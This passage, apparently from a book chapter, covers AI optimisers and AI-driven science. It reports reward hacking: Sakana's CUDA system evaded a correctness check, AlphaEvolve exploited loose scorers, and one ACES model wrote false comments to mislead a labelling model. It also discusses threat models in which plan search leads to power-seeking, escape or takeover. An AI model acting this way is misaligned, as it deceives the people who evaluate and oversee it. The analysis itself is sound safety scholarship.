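In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a similar system, the AI CUDA Engineer, which rewrites routines for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. Sakana reported that many of the rewritten routines ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Within days, outside programmers reran some of them and found that one routine, reported to be about 150 times faster, was three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let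 some programs avoid the correctness check.

According to the outside programmers' reconstruction, the test first ran the standard version and left the correct answer in the processor's memory. It then ran the new routine, which received the same stretch of memory for its output. A routine that did little or no work could leave the old answer in place, and the test would record a correct result produced very quickly. Nobody at Sakana had asked for this, and the language model need not have understood it. A program that used the trick by accident would have outscored programs that did the full computation, and later attempts would have built on it.

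The difference comes from the evaluators rather than the kind of task, since both systems sped up low-level code. The result of Sakana's evaluator depended partly on what an earlier computation had left in memory, and the routine under test could reach that memory. The check for the 48-multiplication scheme was exact algebra. For faster routines, DeepMind compared candidates with the original code on random inputs, and engineers reviewed the final versions.

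AlphaEvolve also exploited loose evaluators when Terence Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems later in 2025. For example, it took advantage of code that tested a condition at a limited number of points when the problem required it to hold everywhere. The team had to tighten the scoring and rerun the search. With a loose enough evaluator, AlphaEvolve would probably have produced results like Sakana's.

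A program's comments can also mislead whoever judges it. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills that each puzzle requires. The goal is to fill an archive with puzzles covering every combination of skills. In one run, the first model began adding comments that falsely listed required skills, such as tree traversal, above code that did something simple and unrelated. The second model copied those skills into its labels, and the archive filled up with puzzles that only looked varied. The developers fixed this by showing the labelling model the code without the comments. This fix is harder to apply to a plan, because a reader has little besides the description to judge it by.

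### Wentworth's argument about the search for plans

In all of these cases somebody could build the circuit or run the program and look more closely. A large plan for the world allows much less of that. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that asking for such a plan is dangerous even if the system does nothing but print it. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, tells the argument as a partly fictional dialogue between the two of them. It runs roughly as follows:

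1. Some goals, such as curing cancer or building a moon base, are so hard that only a powerful plan will achieve them.
2. Suppose someone lists every possible plan for such a goal and ranks the plans by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources. Most also rely on something that picks its steps for their consequences, because that is a fairly simple recipe for achieving almost any goal.
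3. Human values are complicated, and it takes a great deal of information to specify them. Among the plans that acquire resources, those that respect human values are therefore a small minority.
4. A search that ranks plans by their chance of success will therefore probably return one that is hostile to human values.

The list does not include an agent. Wentworth locates the danger in the search for a powerful plan, and the danger is the same whether a machine carries out the plan or hands it to a government. This goes further than Armstrong's worry that a system might phrase a plan to get it adopted, because in Wentworth's case the plan is bad even if the system describes everything honestly.

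Layzell's radio lends some support to the step from the third premise to the fourth. The score left out a condition that the experimenters took for granted, and some of the winning circuits violated it. The experiment has no bearing on the second premise, because a circuit that picks up a stray signal has not acquired resources in any worrying sense, and nobody has a list of all plans from which to count how many involve acquiring resources.

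A further complication is that a search has to score most plans by prediction. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained a controller for the video game Doom entirely inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The controller found a way of moving that kept the imitation monsters from ever shooting a fireball, a trick that doesn't work in the real game. A search that tries enough plans against a flawed predictor will tend to find plans that the predictor is wrong about, and these would more often be useless than hostile.

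### How rare good plans are, and rare among what

The obvious reply to Wentworth is to read the plans and throw away the bad ones. Raemon has two answers, that people may be unable to tell which plans are bad, and that they would have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Whether checking a plan is easier than devising it is a large question in its own right. But a commenter on the post showed that rarity alone makes trouble for any imperfect check. Let there be $r$ harmful plans for every good one, and let the check wrongly pass a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the harmful plans. If it passes every good plan, then

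$$\frac{\text{good plans passed}}{\text{harmful plans passed}} = \frac{1}{r\,\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the check mistakenly passes one harmful plan in a million. If there are 100 harmful plans for each good one, 10,000 good plans pass for every harmful one. But if there are $10^{50}$ harmful plans for each good one, $10^{44}$ harmful plans pass for every good one, so the check is nearly worthless.

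Another commenter thought rarity was a much smaller obstacle than this suggests. People can repeat a check and combine several sources of information, and if nine checks of that quality made their mistakes independently, the error rate would fall to $10^{-54}$ and good plans would again outnumber harmful ones. People can also train a system on their judgements so that it proposes better plans. The objection was that mistakes are seldom independent, since if one reviewer misses a subtle flaw, the next will probably miss it too. Both sides reason correctly from their assumptions, but $10^{50}$ is an illustration, and nobody has measured $r$ for any goal that matters.

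It isn't even clear that $r$ has a single value for a given goal, because "most plans" has no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as a plan and how much weight each plan gets. One commenter compares two ways of asking for a cure for cancer. If the answer has to be a chemical mixture to inject into a patient, then a mixture of tiny robots that seize power and use it to do medical research is technically a solution, but an enormous number of parts would have to fit together. A search would find ordinary drugs far sooner, along with poisons that kill both the tumour and the patient. If the answer has to be a program to run on a server, the program must gain some influence over the outside world before it can affect a patient, and gaining more is then a much shorter step.

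Another commenter imagines using unlimited computing power to search every arrangement of 100 atoms, simulating each one in a vacuum. The search could find a lot of interesting chemistry, but it wouldn't favor a molecule for making people careless about AI, because the simulation contains no people. Wentworth's second premise may well be true of plans that can use anything in the world, but it looks doubtful for molecules.

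### Ngo's substitution test

Yudkowsky's published discussions with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, had prompted the dialogue. Ngo responded by asking what happens to the argument if "cure cancer" is replaced with something else. He proposed nine tasks, lettered A to I: winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the USA, solving the alignment problem, and taking over the galaxy.

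The argument is worded almost the same way for each task, but it is more plausible for some than for others. It plainly fails for chess, since programs have beaten grandmasters for decades without seizing anything. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis as well, but he was willing to concede it for the galaxy. Of the five tasks in between, he asked what about curing cancer would make the argument hold there too. People need a lot of initiative to cure diseases, but they are badly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why machines could beat them at chess so easily.

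One commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Founding a company is hard and closely tied to the real world, so it probably requires a dangerous system.

Isolation seems to be the more useful half of this, but a task's subject is a poor guide to how isolated it is. Another commenter imagined asking an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a particular grandmaster. The best plan might be to ask him how his trip to Madrid went, which would reveal that his opponent knows about his affair and persuade him to lose. Ordinary chess programs never give such advice because they search only moves on a board. If the poem's score depends on readers' praise, manipulating the readers may be easier than writing well, even though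 the task looks harmless.

Sakana's test fits the same pattern. Multiplying matrices has as little to do with the outside world as chess does, but the test ran on a physical machine whose memory the candidate programs could use. Isolation depends on what the search can vary and what affects the score.

Difficulty is harder to use as a dividing line. Ngo asked why danger should begin at the level of building a billion-dollar company and not at tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky. A commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold but argued that there must be one, because a system that can do a sufficiently hard task can also think of ways to betray the people who set it. A narrow program might make a billion dollars on the stock market, but building a product and selling it in an established industry means outwitting competitors, which isn't far from outwitting people in general.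 By this argument, competition with people is a better warning sign than difficulty, and working on the Riemann hypothesis would be safe however hard it was.

### How agentic the first capable system has to be

Several commenters replied to Ngo that a powerful enough optimiser would be dangerous even if its task were chess. It might gather computers to check its calculations, protect its servers from being switched off, or drug the grandmaster it was playing. Ngo agreed but thought this didn't address his question, which was how agentic the *first* system able to do a given task would be. In his view, a highly intelligent and highly agentic system will probably do undesirable things with almost any task, so we learn very little about a task from how such a system behaves.

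Ngo put this in terms of comparative advantage. Humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution shaped their intelligence for building civilisations rather than for mathematics. An AI system might have the opposite profile, strong at science and comparatively weak at gaining power. He expected that systems would eventually become so capable that they could take over easily, even though it was not what they were best at. He wondered whether they could do some very valuable task before then. Yudkowsky thinks not, because he considers intelligence and agency to be tightly linked. Ngo was less sure, since evolution pushed humans so hard towards agency that they are weak evidence about other kinds of mind. Another commenter added that humans may have left the Riemann hypothesis unsolved mainly because few of them were interested in it, which would weaken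 the comparison.

The mathematical results of 2026 only partly support Ngo's view. AI systems have produced major theorems while remaining, by most accounts, far from able to take over the world. However, the Navier–Stokes proof came from thousands of agents working together, not from a system that passively answers questions. OpenAI may have built it that way for speed. The result suggests that the first system to do something hard will often be whichever one its developers can get working soonest, but it doesn't show that a less agentic system would have failed.

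### Plans that contain a planner

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, doubted that anyone could write down a sufficiently ambitious plan in advance. A plan for a series of biological experiments has to specify what to do after every possible result. With ten possible results at each of 20 steps, there would be $10^{20}$ branches, and a surprising result may require the experimenter to rethink the theory behind all the later steps. The practical way to shorten such a plan is to include something that can reason and instruct it to do some science and make sense of the results.

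The commenters discussed whether an oracle could write a chess book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. If the book predicted each of his replies with 98% confidence, all its predictions in a 40-move line would be right only about 45% of the time, because $0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$. Real openings are far less predictable. One commenter looked for a line that left Carlsen's side little choice, and found one that players followed through all six moves only about a fifth of the time.

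Soares concluded that an oracle faced with a hard enough request can respond in only four ways. It can report that it found no plan, or run out of time or memory. It can return a plan that involves running a reasoner, in which case people have to make that reasoner safe. Or it can ask for fresh observations at every step and return one action at a time, which effectively makes it the player. He allowed that a cure for cancer might be an exception, since a vast amount of fast trial and error could be enough. He also accepted, when a commenter pressed him, that instructions can sometimes compress a plan a good deal without containing a full reasoner, as with rules of thumb for beating weak chess players.

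Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, has considered a request for a plan to build nanobots, machines on the scale of molecules, and he worries about the same two places that Bostrom named. The printed plan might look like a nanobot plan but really be a booby trap. To avoid this, people would need either to be confident that the system was trying to design nanobots, which Byrnes regards as the whole alignment problem, or to understand the plan thoroughly even though they couldn't have invented it. He found the second option conceivable but fraught.

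One reply held that failures more typically occur without a trap, when the system does exactly what it was asked but the request leaves out something that matters. For instance, a team might ask for a cheap fusion generator and receive a working design that also makes it easy to build bombs. The team had not thought to ask about bombs, and an honest system with no goal involving them would have had no reason to mention them.

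Byrnes's other worry was that the system might break out and take over while people were still waiting for the plan. He thinks a plan that needs new insights can only come from something like an agent, which chooses what to read, sets itself smaller goals and learns more about, say, the chemistry of boron. All of this could in principle stay internal. Reading another article about boron is harmless, but seizing more computing power would serve the same goal of understanding boron better. Byrnes knew of no way to build a powerful system that would reliably stop at harmless steps like reading. Some software agents have since gained access that nobody gave them.

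## Scientific hypotheses and the need for experiment

Proof establishes a mathematical claim, but a claim in empirical science needs physical experiment, as King notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). No program can check the claim "this drug kills leukaemia cells" the way a kernel checks a proof, because its truth depends on the cells and not on the wording. Similarly, a system that has read widely about boron may still reach a question that the articles don't answer, and then somebody has to make the compound and measure it.

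A system can still find a good hypothesis in text alone. King's example is Don Swanson, who in 1986 combined published findings about fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. No publication had connected fish oil with the syndrome, so Swanson's hypothesis was new, but testing it required giving patients fish oil.

### Representing and intervening

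In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking complained that philosophers of science had studied how theories represent the world and neglected how experimenters change it. He described physicists who changed the electric charge on a tiny niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. He thought that being able to use electrons this way was a better reason to believe in them than any theory that mentions them. In Hacking's terms, an answer-only system can represent the world but depends on others to intervene in it by running experiments.

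People sometimes act to learn something or to make thinking easier. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio called these *epistemic actions*, and distinguished them from *pragmatic actions*, which bring a person closer to a goal. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994) describes their study of the video game Tetris, in which players must rotate falling shapes and fit them together. Players often took epistemic actions by rotating a shape further than it needed to go. Turning it on the screen and looking took about a third of a second, while imagining the same turn took about a second.

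Adding a drug to cells in a dish to see what it does is an epistemic action, while prescribing it to treat a patient is a pragmatic one. A clinical trial is a mix of the two, since the doctors want to learn whether the drug works and the patients want to get better. The distinction depends on why somebody acts, not on how much the act changes. An experiment done only to learn whether a virus spreads through the air could still release the virus. Byrnes's imagined system, which seizes computers to understand boron better, would also be taking an epistemic action.

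### Two variables that agree

A small example shows what an intervention can add. Suppose a biologist has recorded whether two genes, $X$ and $Y$, are on (1) or off (0) in many cells. Each gene is on in half the cells, and the two are in the same state in 80% of them. Therefore both are on in 40% of cells, both are off in 40%, only $X$ is on in 10%, and only $Y$ is on in 10%.

If $X$ causes $Y$, then $X$ is on half the time and $Y$ copies it with probability 0.8, so both are on with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. If $Y$ causes $X$, the same calculation with $X$ and $Y$ swapped gives the same four percentages. Each recorded cell is equally probable under both hypotheses, so recording a million more would not change the odds between them.

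The biologist can instead switch on one gene herself and watch the other. In the notation introduced earlier, this is $do(X=1)$. The table includes a third possibility, that a hidden factor controls both genes.

| Hypothesis | Chance that $X$ and $Y$ agree when she only watches | Chance that $Y=1$ after $do(X=1)$ | Chance that $X=1$ after $do(Y=1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ causes $Y$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
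| $Y$ causes $X$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose she thinks the first two hypotheses equally likely and has ruled out the third. Each time she sets $X$ to 1 and finds $Y=1$, the odds in favour of "$X$ causes $Y$" go up by a factor of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. Each time she finds $Y=0$, they change by a factor of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. If $X$ really does cause $Y$, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

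$$0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.193$$

per trial. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, and $3.00/0.193 \approx 15.5$, so she should expect to need about 16 trials. Luck matters a good deal at this scale. If $Y$ is on in 13 of the 16 trials, the odds reach about 29 to 1, but with 12 they reach only about 7 to 1. If $Y$ causes $X$ instead, about 14 trials should bring the odds to 20 to 1 the other way.

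These trials would not separate the second hypothesis from the third, since both predict 0.5. For that she has to set $Y$ as well.

An answer-only system that received just the records could write down all three hypotheses, but however intelligent it was, nothing in the records would favour one over another. To choose between them, it would need a further assumption or fact. For instance, if $X$ always switches on before $Y$, then $Y$ cannot be the cause. The system might also find that somebody had already published the experiment. Real systems have this advantage, because the scientific literature reports the results of many interventions.

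### Co-Scientist

In two systems described in *Nature* in May 2026, software proposes hypotheses and people test them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system. A scientist types in a research goal, and several agents built on Google's Gemini model work on it. One drafts hypotheses from the literature, another criticises them with the help of web search, and a third compares them in simulated debates. Each hypothesis gets an Elo rating, as used in chess, based on its wins and losses. Another agent rewrites hypotheses for later rounds.

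Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose as the system spent more time computing. Later hypotheses beat earlier ones in the model's own debates, but this does not show that they were more often true. Human experts only mildly favoured Co-Scientist. On 11 problems, they ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, compared with the 2.5 that each system would have averaged if all four were equally good.

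Laboratory tests are better evidence, because a cell's response to a drug doesn't depend on how persuasive the argument for the drug is. King says that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world doesn't set out to deceive an experimenter. Google's main test concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for new uses, and oncologists chose five of its 30 highest-ranked candidates for this cancer. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One of these, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial on patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but the cell tests could not show whether it would help them.

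The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts picked three of its suggestions to test, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. In the most sensitive line of leukaemia cells, a concentration of 10 nanomolar halved growth, compared with 180 nanomolar in non-leukaemic control cells. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold gap. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose that halved their growth would have slowed the growth of the control cells even more.

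In a study of liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver), experts chose three of the system's proposed targets. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small laboratory-grown models of liver tissue without poisoning the cells. Across the single drugs and the liver targets, six of the eleven proposals that people selected and tested had the hoped-for effect. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same experts succeed with their own ideas. The experts also did much of the selecting, so the result depends on their judgment as well as the software.

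The third test used a question that researchers had already answered but not yet published. They had discovered how certain packages of bacterial DNA, some of which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species. Within two days of being asked, Co-Scientist produced a top-ranked hypothesis that matched their finding that the packages use the tails of many different viruses. This answer was not novel in the sense used so far, because the researchers already knew it, but that also made the test a good one, since the hypothesis could be checked against completed experiments.

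### Robin

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, went further by reading the results of each experiment and proposing the next. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, describe a search for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin combines an agent that reviews literature, another that evaluates candidate drugs and a third that analyses data. The work went as follows:

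1. From the literature, Robin hypothesised that it would help to boost a layer of cells behind the retina that engulfs and clears away debris. It evaluated molecules that might do this, and people tested ten.
2. Robin analysed the results and found that a compound called Y-27632 increased the engulfing. It proposed measuring which genes became more active in the treated cells. People did the experiment, and Robin's analysis picked out a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells.
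3. Using the first round of data, Robin suggested more drugs. People tested those too, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors already prescribe for glaucoma, another eye disease.

FutureHouse says that Robin generated all the hypotheses, experiment choices and data analyses, while people did the physical work. People also chose the disease and built the workflow, but the division of labor still differs from Co-Scientist's. Robin's second set of drugs depended on the lab results from the first. Robots could in principle do the researchers' physical work.

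The version in *Nature* adds a proposal to use KL001, an experimental drug that affects the cells' daily rhythm. FutureHouse believes that nobody had suggested this mechanism before. Ripasudil is a more modest case. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's developers said it was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. The article also says that some critics called the idea obvious in retrospect, though an idea can seem obvious in retrospect even if nobody had tested it.

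Neither system has yet produced a proven treatment. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the proposals from both still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, and that a scientist would always be involved. Both systems ran on models that were old by the time the papers appeared (Gemini 2.0 for Co-Scientist, and OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 for Robin). Newer models may well propose better hypotheses, but they would still lack the results of experiments that nobody has done, and of many that were done but never published. Gottweis and colleagues list poor access to negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations. A system that reads only published work can propose a drug as a new idea when a laboratory has already tested it, found that it failed, and not reported the result.

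### Who discovered the enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its new molecular biology laboratory had made a discovery with little human direction. Its scientists gave Claude agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked them to find interesting new ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, similar to the pattern that led biologists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

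Anthropic named the enzymes ARTs, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected a new mechanism for editing genes. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, considered the work a major advance because the AI had done it mostly by itself, but noted that the company's experts did not know what the system does.

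Some biologists thought that this gap was the whole problem. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, cites one biologist's widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. The agents did look for further evidence in data from a 2022 experiment on infected microbes, and found high levels of the RNA that the repeating pattern encodes. This is consistent with the RNA helping the enzyme, but as with the biologist's records of $X$ and $Y$, the data show that things occur together without showing why. Removing the pattern from a virus and seeing what the virus can no longer do would be a more direct test.

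A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he had used Claude for about three of those years. He had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript on the enzymes, and his group had shared its analysis of the same 2022 data. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team could not see them, and that it knew of no published description of the system.

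Anthropic's scientists apparently did not foresee the result, which makes it a novel answer, but specialists already knew at least part of it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems, and a 2023 patent filing covers the enzymes and lists Mestre as a co-inventor. Anthropic's claim that nobody had published the whole system could still be true.

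It is harder to establish whether Claude worked the pattern out or had seen it before. Mestre doubted that agents could have found something so rare so quickly. However, 950 agents running for 21 hours would do nearly 20,000 hours of work, so the elapsed time is a poor measure of the effort. Both groups also used the same 2022 data, and Mestre himself allowed that it might be a coincidence. The description of the enzymes would read the same either way, as would the Navier–Stokes proof, whose origins are also disputed. An experiment on the enzymes would not help, because it would only show what they do. The agents' logs and Anthropic's training records could help to settle the matter, but Anthropic did not publish even the exact prompts.

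### How much choosing the experiments adds

Robin's second round suggests that a system does better when it can request new data, but one case cannot show by how much. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) measured this on simulated problems. Each simulator follows a hidden law, which a program has to recover from a limited number of queries. In each query, the program sets the inputs and receives the result, much as the biologist set $X$ and observed $Y$.

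Their system asks language models for several rival laws and calculates where their predictions differ most. It queries the simulator at that point, refits the laws to the enlarged data and repeats. Once one law looks stable, the system switches to queries that help determine that law's details. The table gives results on NewtonBench, a set of problems based on altered laws of physics.

| Method | Chooses its experiments | Correct form of the law | Accurate predictions |
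|---|---|---|---|
| PySR, which fits equations to given data | No | 24.1% | 74.5% |
| Bayesian optimisation | Yes | 24.5% | 68.5% |
| Bayesian experimental design | Yes | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| Language model alone | Yes | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | Yes | 67.6% | 81.5% |

With fixed data, PySR predicted the results accurately on about three-quarters of the problems but found the right law on only about a quarter. LLM-AutoSciLab improved the predictions a little and nearly tripled the share of correct laws. A wrong equation can fit all the data at hand and fail elsewhere, and a well-chosen query collects data where it fails.

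Three other methods also chose their own experiments but did no better than PySR, or did much worse, so choosing experiments was not enough by itself. LLM-AutoSciLab also gets its hypotheses from language models, unlike PySR, so the experiments cannot account for the whole gap. Removing the part of the system that picks queries according to its rival hypotheses substantially lowered performance on all three sets of problems, which is more direct evidence that the choice of experiments matters.

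LLM-AutoSciLab's advantage was smaller in the second set, which simulates enzyme reactions. It found the correct law 35.1% of the time, compared with 31.6% for Bayesian experimental design and 7.9% for PySR. In the third set, the task was to find the network of genes that switch each other on and off, a larger version of the $X$ and $Y$ problem. LLM-AutoSciLab recovered the entire network in 31.1% of cases, compared with 6.7% for the best method with fixed data.

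Kabra and colleagues estimate that their system needs between a fifth and a half as many queries as its strongest competitors. The range is rough because they give the budget for the enzyme problems as 20 queries in one place and 60 in another. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model might do better at proposing rival laws. Their main tests on physics problems had no measurement error, and in the gene problems, even moderate noise sharply reduced the share of networks recovered in full. In a real laboratory, such noise would be unavoidable, and each query would also use materials and time and could fail.

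## Laboratories in which AI runs its own experiments

Robin could choose an experiment and analyse the results, but people had to run the experiment. Some laboratories now let software send instructions directly to robots and instruments. King calls a laboratory *self-driving* when its software selects the experiments, has machines run them and analyses the results, within a domain that people have defined. If the system also forms and revises hypotheses, he calls it an AI Scientist.

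An AI that runs its own laboratory experiments acts on the physical world, so it could in principle surprise people by its means as well as its findings. In the cases below, the surprises were almost entirely in the findings. This depends a lot on which choices the software makes at each step and which ones people made when they equipped the laboratory.

### How the loop works

Suppose a laboratory wants yeast to grow better in acid. The example is invented, but most such laboratories go through similar steps.

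| Step | Example | Who usually chooses | What may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make yeast grow better in acid | People | Anything they are willing to pay for |
| Hypothesis | Extra lysine protects yeast from acid | Software, often with people picking from its list | Any claim that its database or language model can express |
| Protocol | Grow yeast with four doses of lysine, with and without acid, six copies of each | Software, with people checking | Ingredients in stock, doses, times, temperatures |
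| Machine instructions | Move 5 microlitres from tube A1 to well B3 | Software | Commands that the robots accept |
| Measurement | Record how cloudy each well becomes | Machines, by a method that people set up | The readings, including errors |
| Revision | Lysine failed, so try a related compound | Software, sometimes with people passing on the data | The hypothesis and the next protocol |

After the last step, the loop returns to the hypothesis, and the goal stays the same. The software can write any protocol, but the robots can't supply an ingredient that the laboratory doesn't stock.

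If a protocol can combine 20 ingredients at 10 doses each, there are still $10^{20}$ possible mixtures. Nobody can predict which will work best, so the best one may well be a novel answer. The way the system finds it is much less surprising, since every candidate is a mixture of the same 20 ingredients in a small plastic well.

The goal also affects how the system picks its experiments. If people only want to know whether lysine helps, the system can choose the protocol that best distinguishes between the hypotheses, and either result is useful. If they want as much growth as possible, it keeps whichever mixture gives the highest reading. This is selection by effects, so the system treats an instrument fault that raises the reading as an improvement.

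### From Adam to A-Lab

King says that Jan Żytkow and colleagues were the first to let an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. King's group later built Adam, which he describes as the first machine to make new scientific discoveries by forming hypotheses and testing them physically. The group reported these discoveries in 2009.

Adam studied what individual yeast genes do. It stored biological knowledge and its own rival hypotheses as statements in formal logic. It then picked experiments that would come out differently under different hypotheses, had robots carry them out, and updated the probability of each hypothesis, much as the biologist did with her two genes. A later robot, Eve, looked for drugs. It relied less on explicit hypotheses and more on efficient searching. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories.

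Adam could use only knowledge that people had encoded in logic. In 2023, a team at Carnegie Mellon University presented Coscientist, which used language models instead. (It is unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist.) Coscientist could search the internet and technical documentation, write and run code, and pass instructions to automated equipment. People named a compound, and Coscientist worked out how to make it. Software could now write a much wider range of protocols, but the instruments could still do only what they had done before.

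*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats experiments like Coscientist's as good evidence that a system can work with a particular apparatus and procedure, but as much weaker evidence of how it would handle long unattended runs, rare hazards or other instruments.

A-Lab, also from 2023, had trouble with the measurement step. Researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind gave it a list of inorganic compounds to make. A-Lab chose which powders to mix and how hot to bake them, identified the product from its X-ray pattern, and tried another recipe if the product was wrong. The original paper in *Nature* claimed that it made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts that outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and that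 a correction followed. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the count as 36 of 57, which seems to be the corrected figure.

Much of the criticism concerned the arrangement of atoms. Two metals might alternate in a regular pattern in a predicted compound but be scattered at random over the same positions in a known one. The X-ray patterns can look very similar, and critics including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop argued that A-Lab had probably made many of the known, scattered versions and reported them as new.

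The drop from 41 to 36 is modest. The question of novelty matters more, because a compound that somebody had already made is not a discovery. A-Lab also judged its own products and stopped looking for a better recipe once its software reported success, so a misread X-ray pattern could end the search and be published as a successful synthesis.

### A cheaper protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks asked GPT-5 to lower the cost of making a protein in a mixture of cell extracts and nutrients, without living cells. An instrument could score the results. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months. It reduced the cost by about 40% compared with a published benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. One researcher on the project recalled that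 both companies were somewhat surprised when the first designs produced any protein at all.

The surprise was in the recipe, since people already knew the protein and knew that mixtures of this kind could make it. A cost of this kind has the form

$$\text{cost per gram} = \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{m}$$

where $p_i$ is the price of ingredient $i$, $q_i$ is the amount used, and $m$ is the mass of protein produced. A search can lower the cost by using cheaper ingredients, using less of them, or getting more protein out.

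It can also lower the *reported* cost by making $m$ look larger than it is. Laboratories often measure a protein by how brightly it glows. If one ingredient glowed by itself and raised the reading by two-thirds, the apparent cost would fall by 40% without any extra protein. Laboratories usually guard against this by running the same mixture without the DNA that encodes the protein, because any glow that remains must come from something else. Nothing suggests that GPT-5's result was such an error, and Jewett, who knows the benchmark well, called it "a pretty big deal". But the search would have favored such an error as much as a real saving, and even a rare error has many chances to occur among 36,000 mixtures.

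### Hypotheses that failed in yeast

A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden was used to look for explanations rather than to improve a number. King is the senior author of the study. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes how the team collected about 60,000 known relationships in the biology of brewer's yeast and searched them for patterns with inductive logic programming, a method that produces explicit rules. An invented example of such a rule is that if losing a gene makes yeast sensitive to a chemical, and that gene helps to make an amino acid, then adding the amino acid may protect the yeast from the chemical.

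The search produced 735 sets of rules. Combined with measurements of the substances inside yeast cells, they gave 1,933 hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. The team used the language model only after this, to design experiments that the laboratory could run and to translate them into instructions for the robots. They kept it out of the earlier reasoning because language models can be inconsistent and make unsupported claims.

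Researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids: glutamate, arginine, proline, glutamine and lysine. The robots added these amino acids to yeast under different chemical stresses, tracked its growth, and took samples at the end for a mass spectrometer to measure the substances in the cells.

One result was that arginine made caffeine more harmful to yeast than either substance's separate effect would suggest. A common way to test for this is to multiply the separate effects. If caffeine alone left growth at 60% of normal and arginine alone left it at 95%, both together should leave it at $0.60 \times 0.95 = 57\%$. Growth of 45% would then mean that the two reinforce each other. (These figures are invented, and the study may have used a different test.)

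Other predictions failed, wholly or in part. Arginine did not rescue yeast from lithium. Glutamate did make yeast more sensitive to a compound called spermine, but it didn't build up inside the cells as predicted, so the explanation was probably wrong even though the effect was real. The laboratory would have missed this problem if it had measured only growth.

The most interesting result also began with a failure, when the data didn't support the system's prediction that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid by a particular mechanism. The researchers fed the new measurements back into the software, which ranked other compounds that might explain resistance to the acid. It suggested aminoadipate, which yeast produces while making lysine. In the next experiment, growth in formic acid improved by about 7% for each additional millimole of aminoadipate per litre. The researchers say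 nobody had shown this before.

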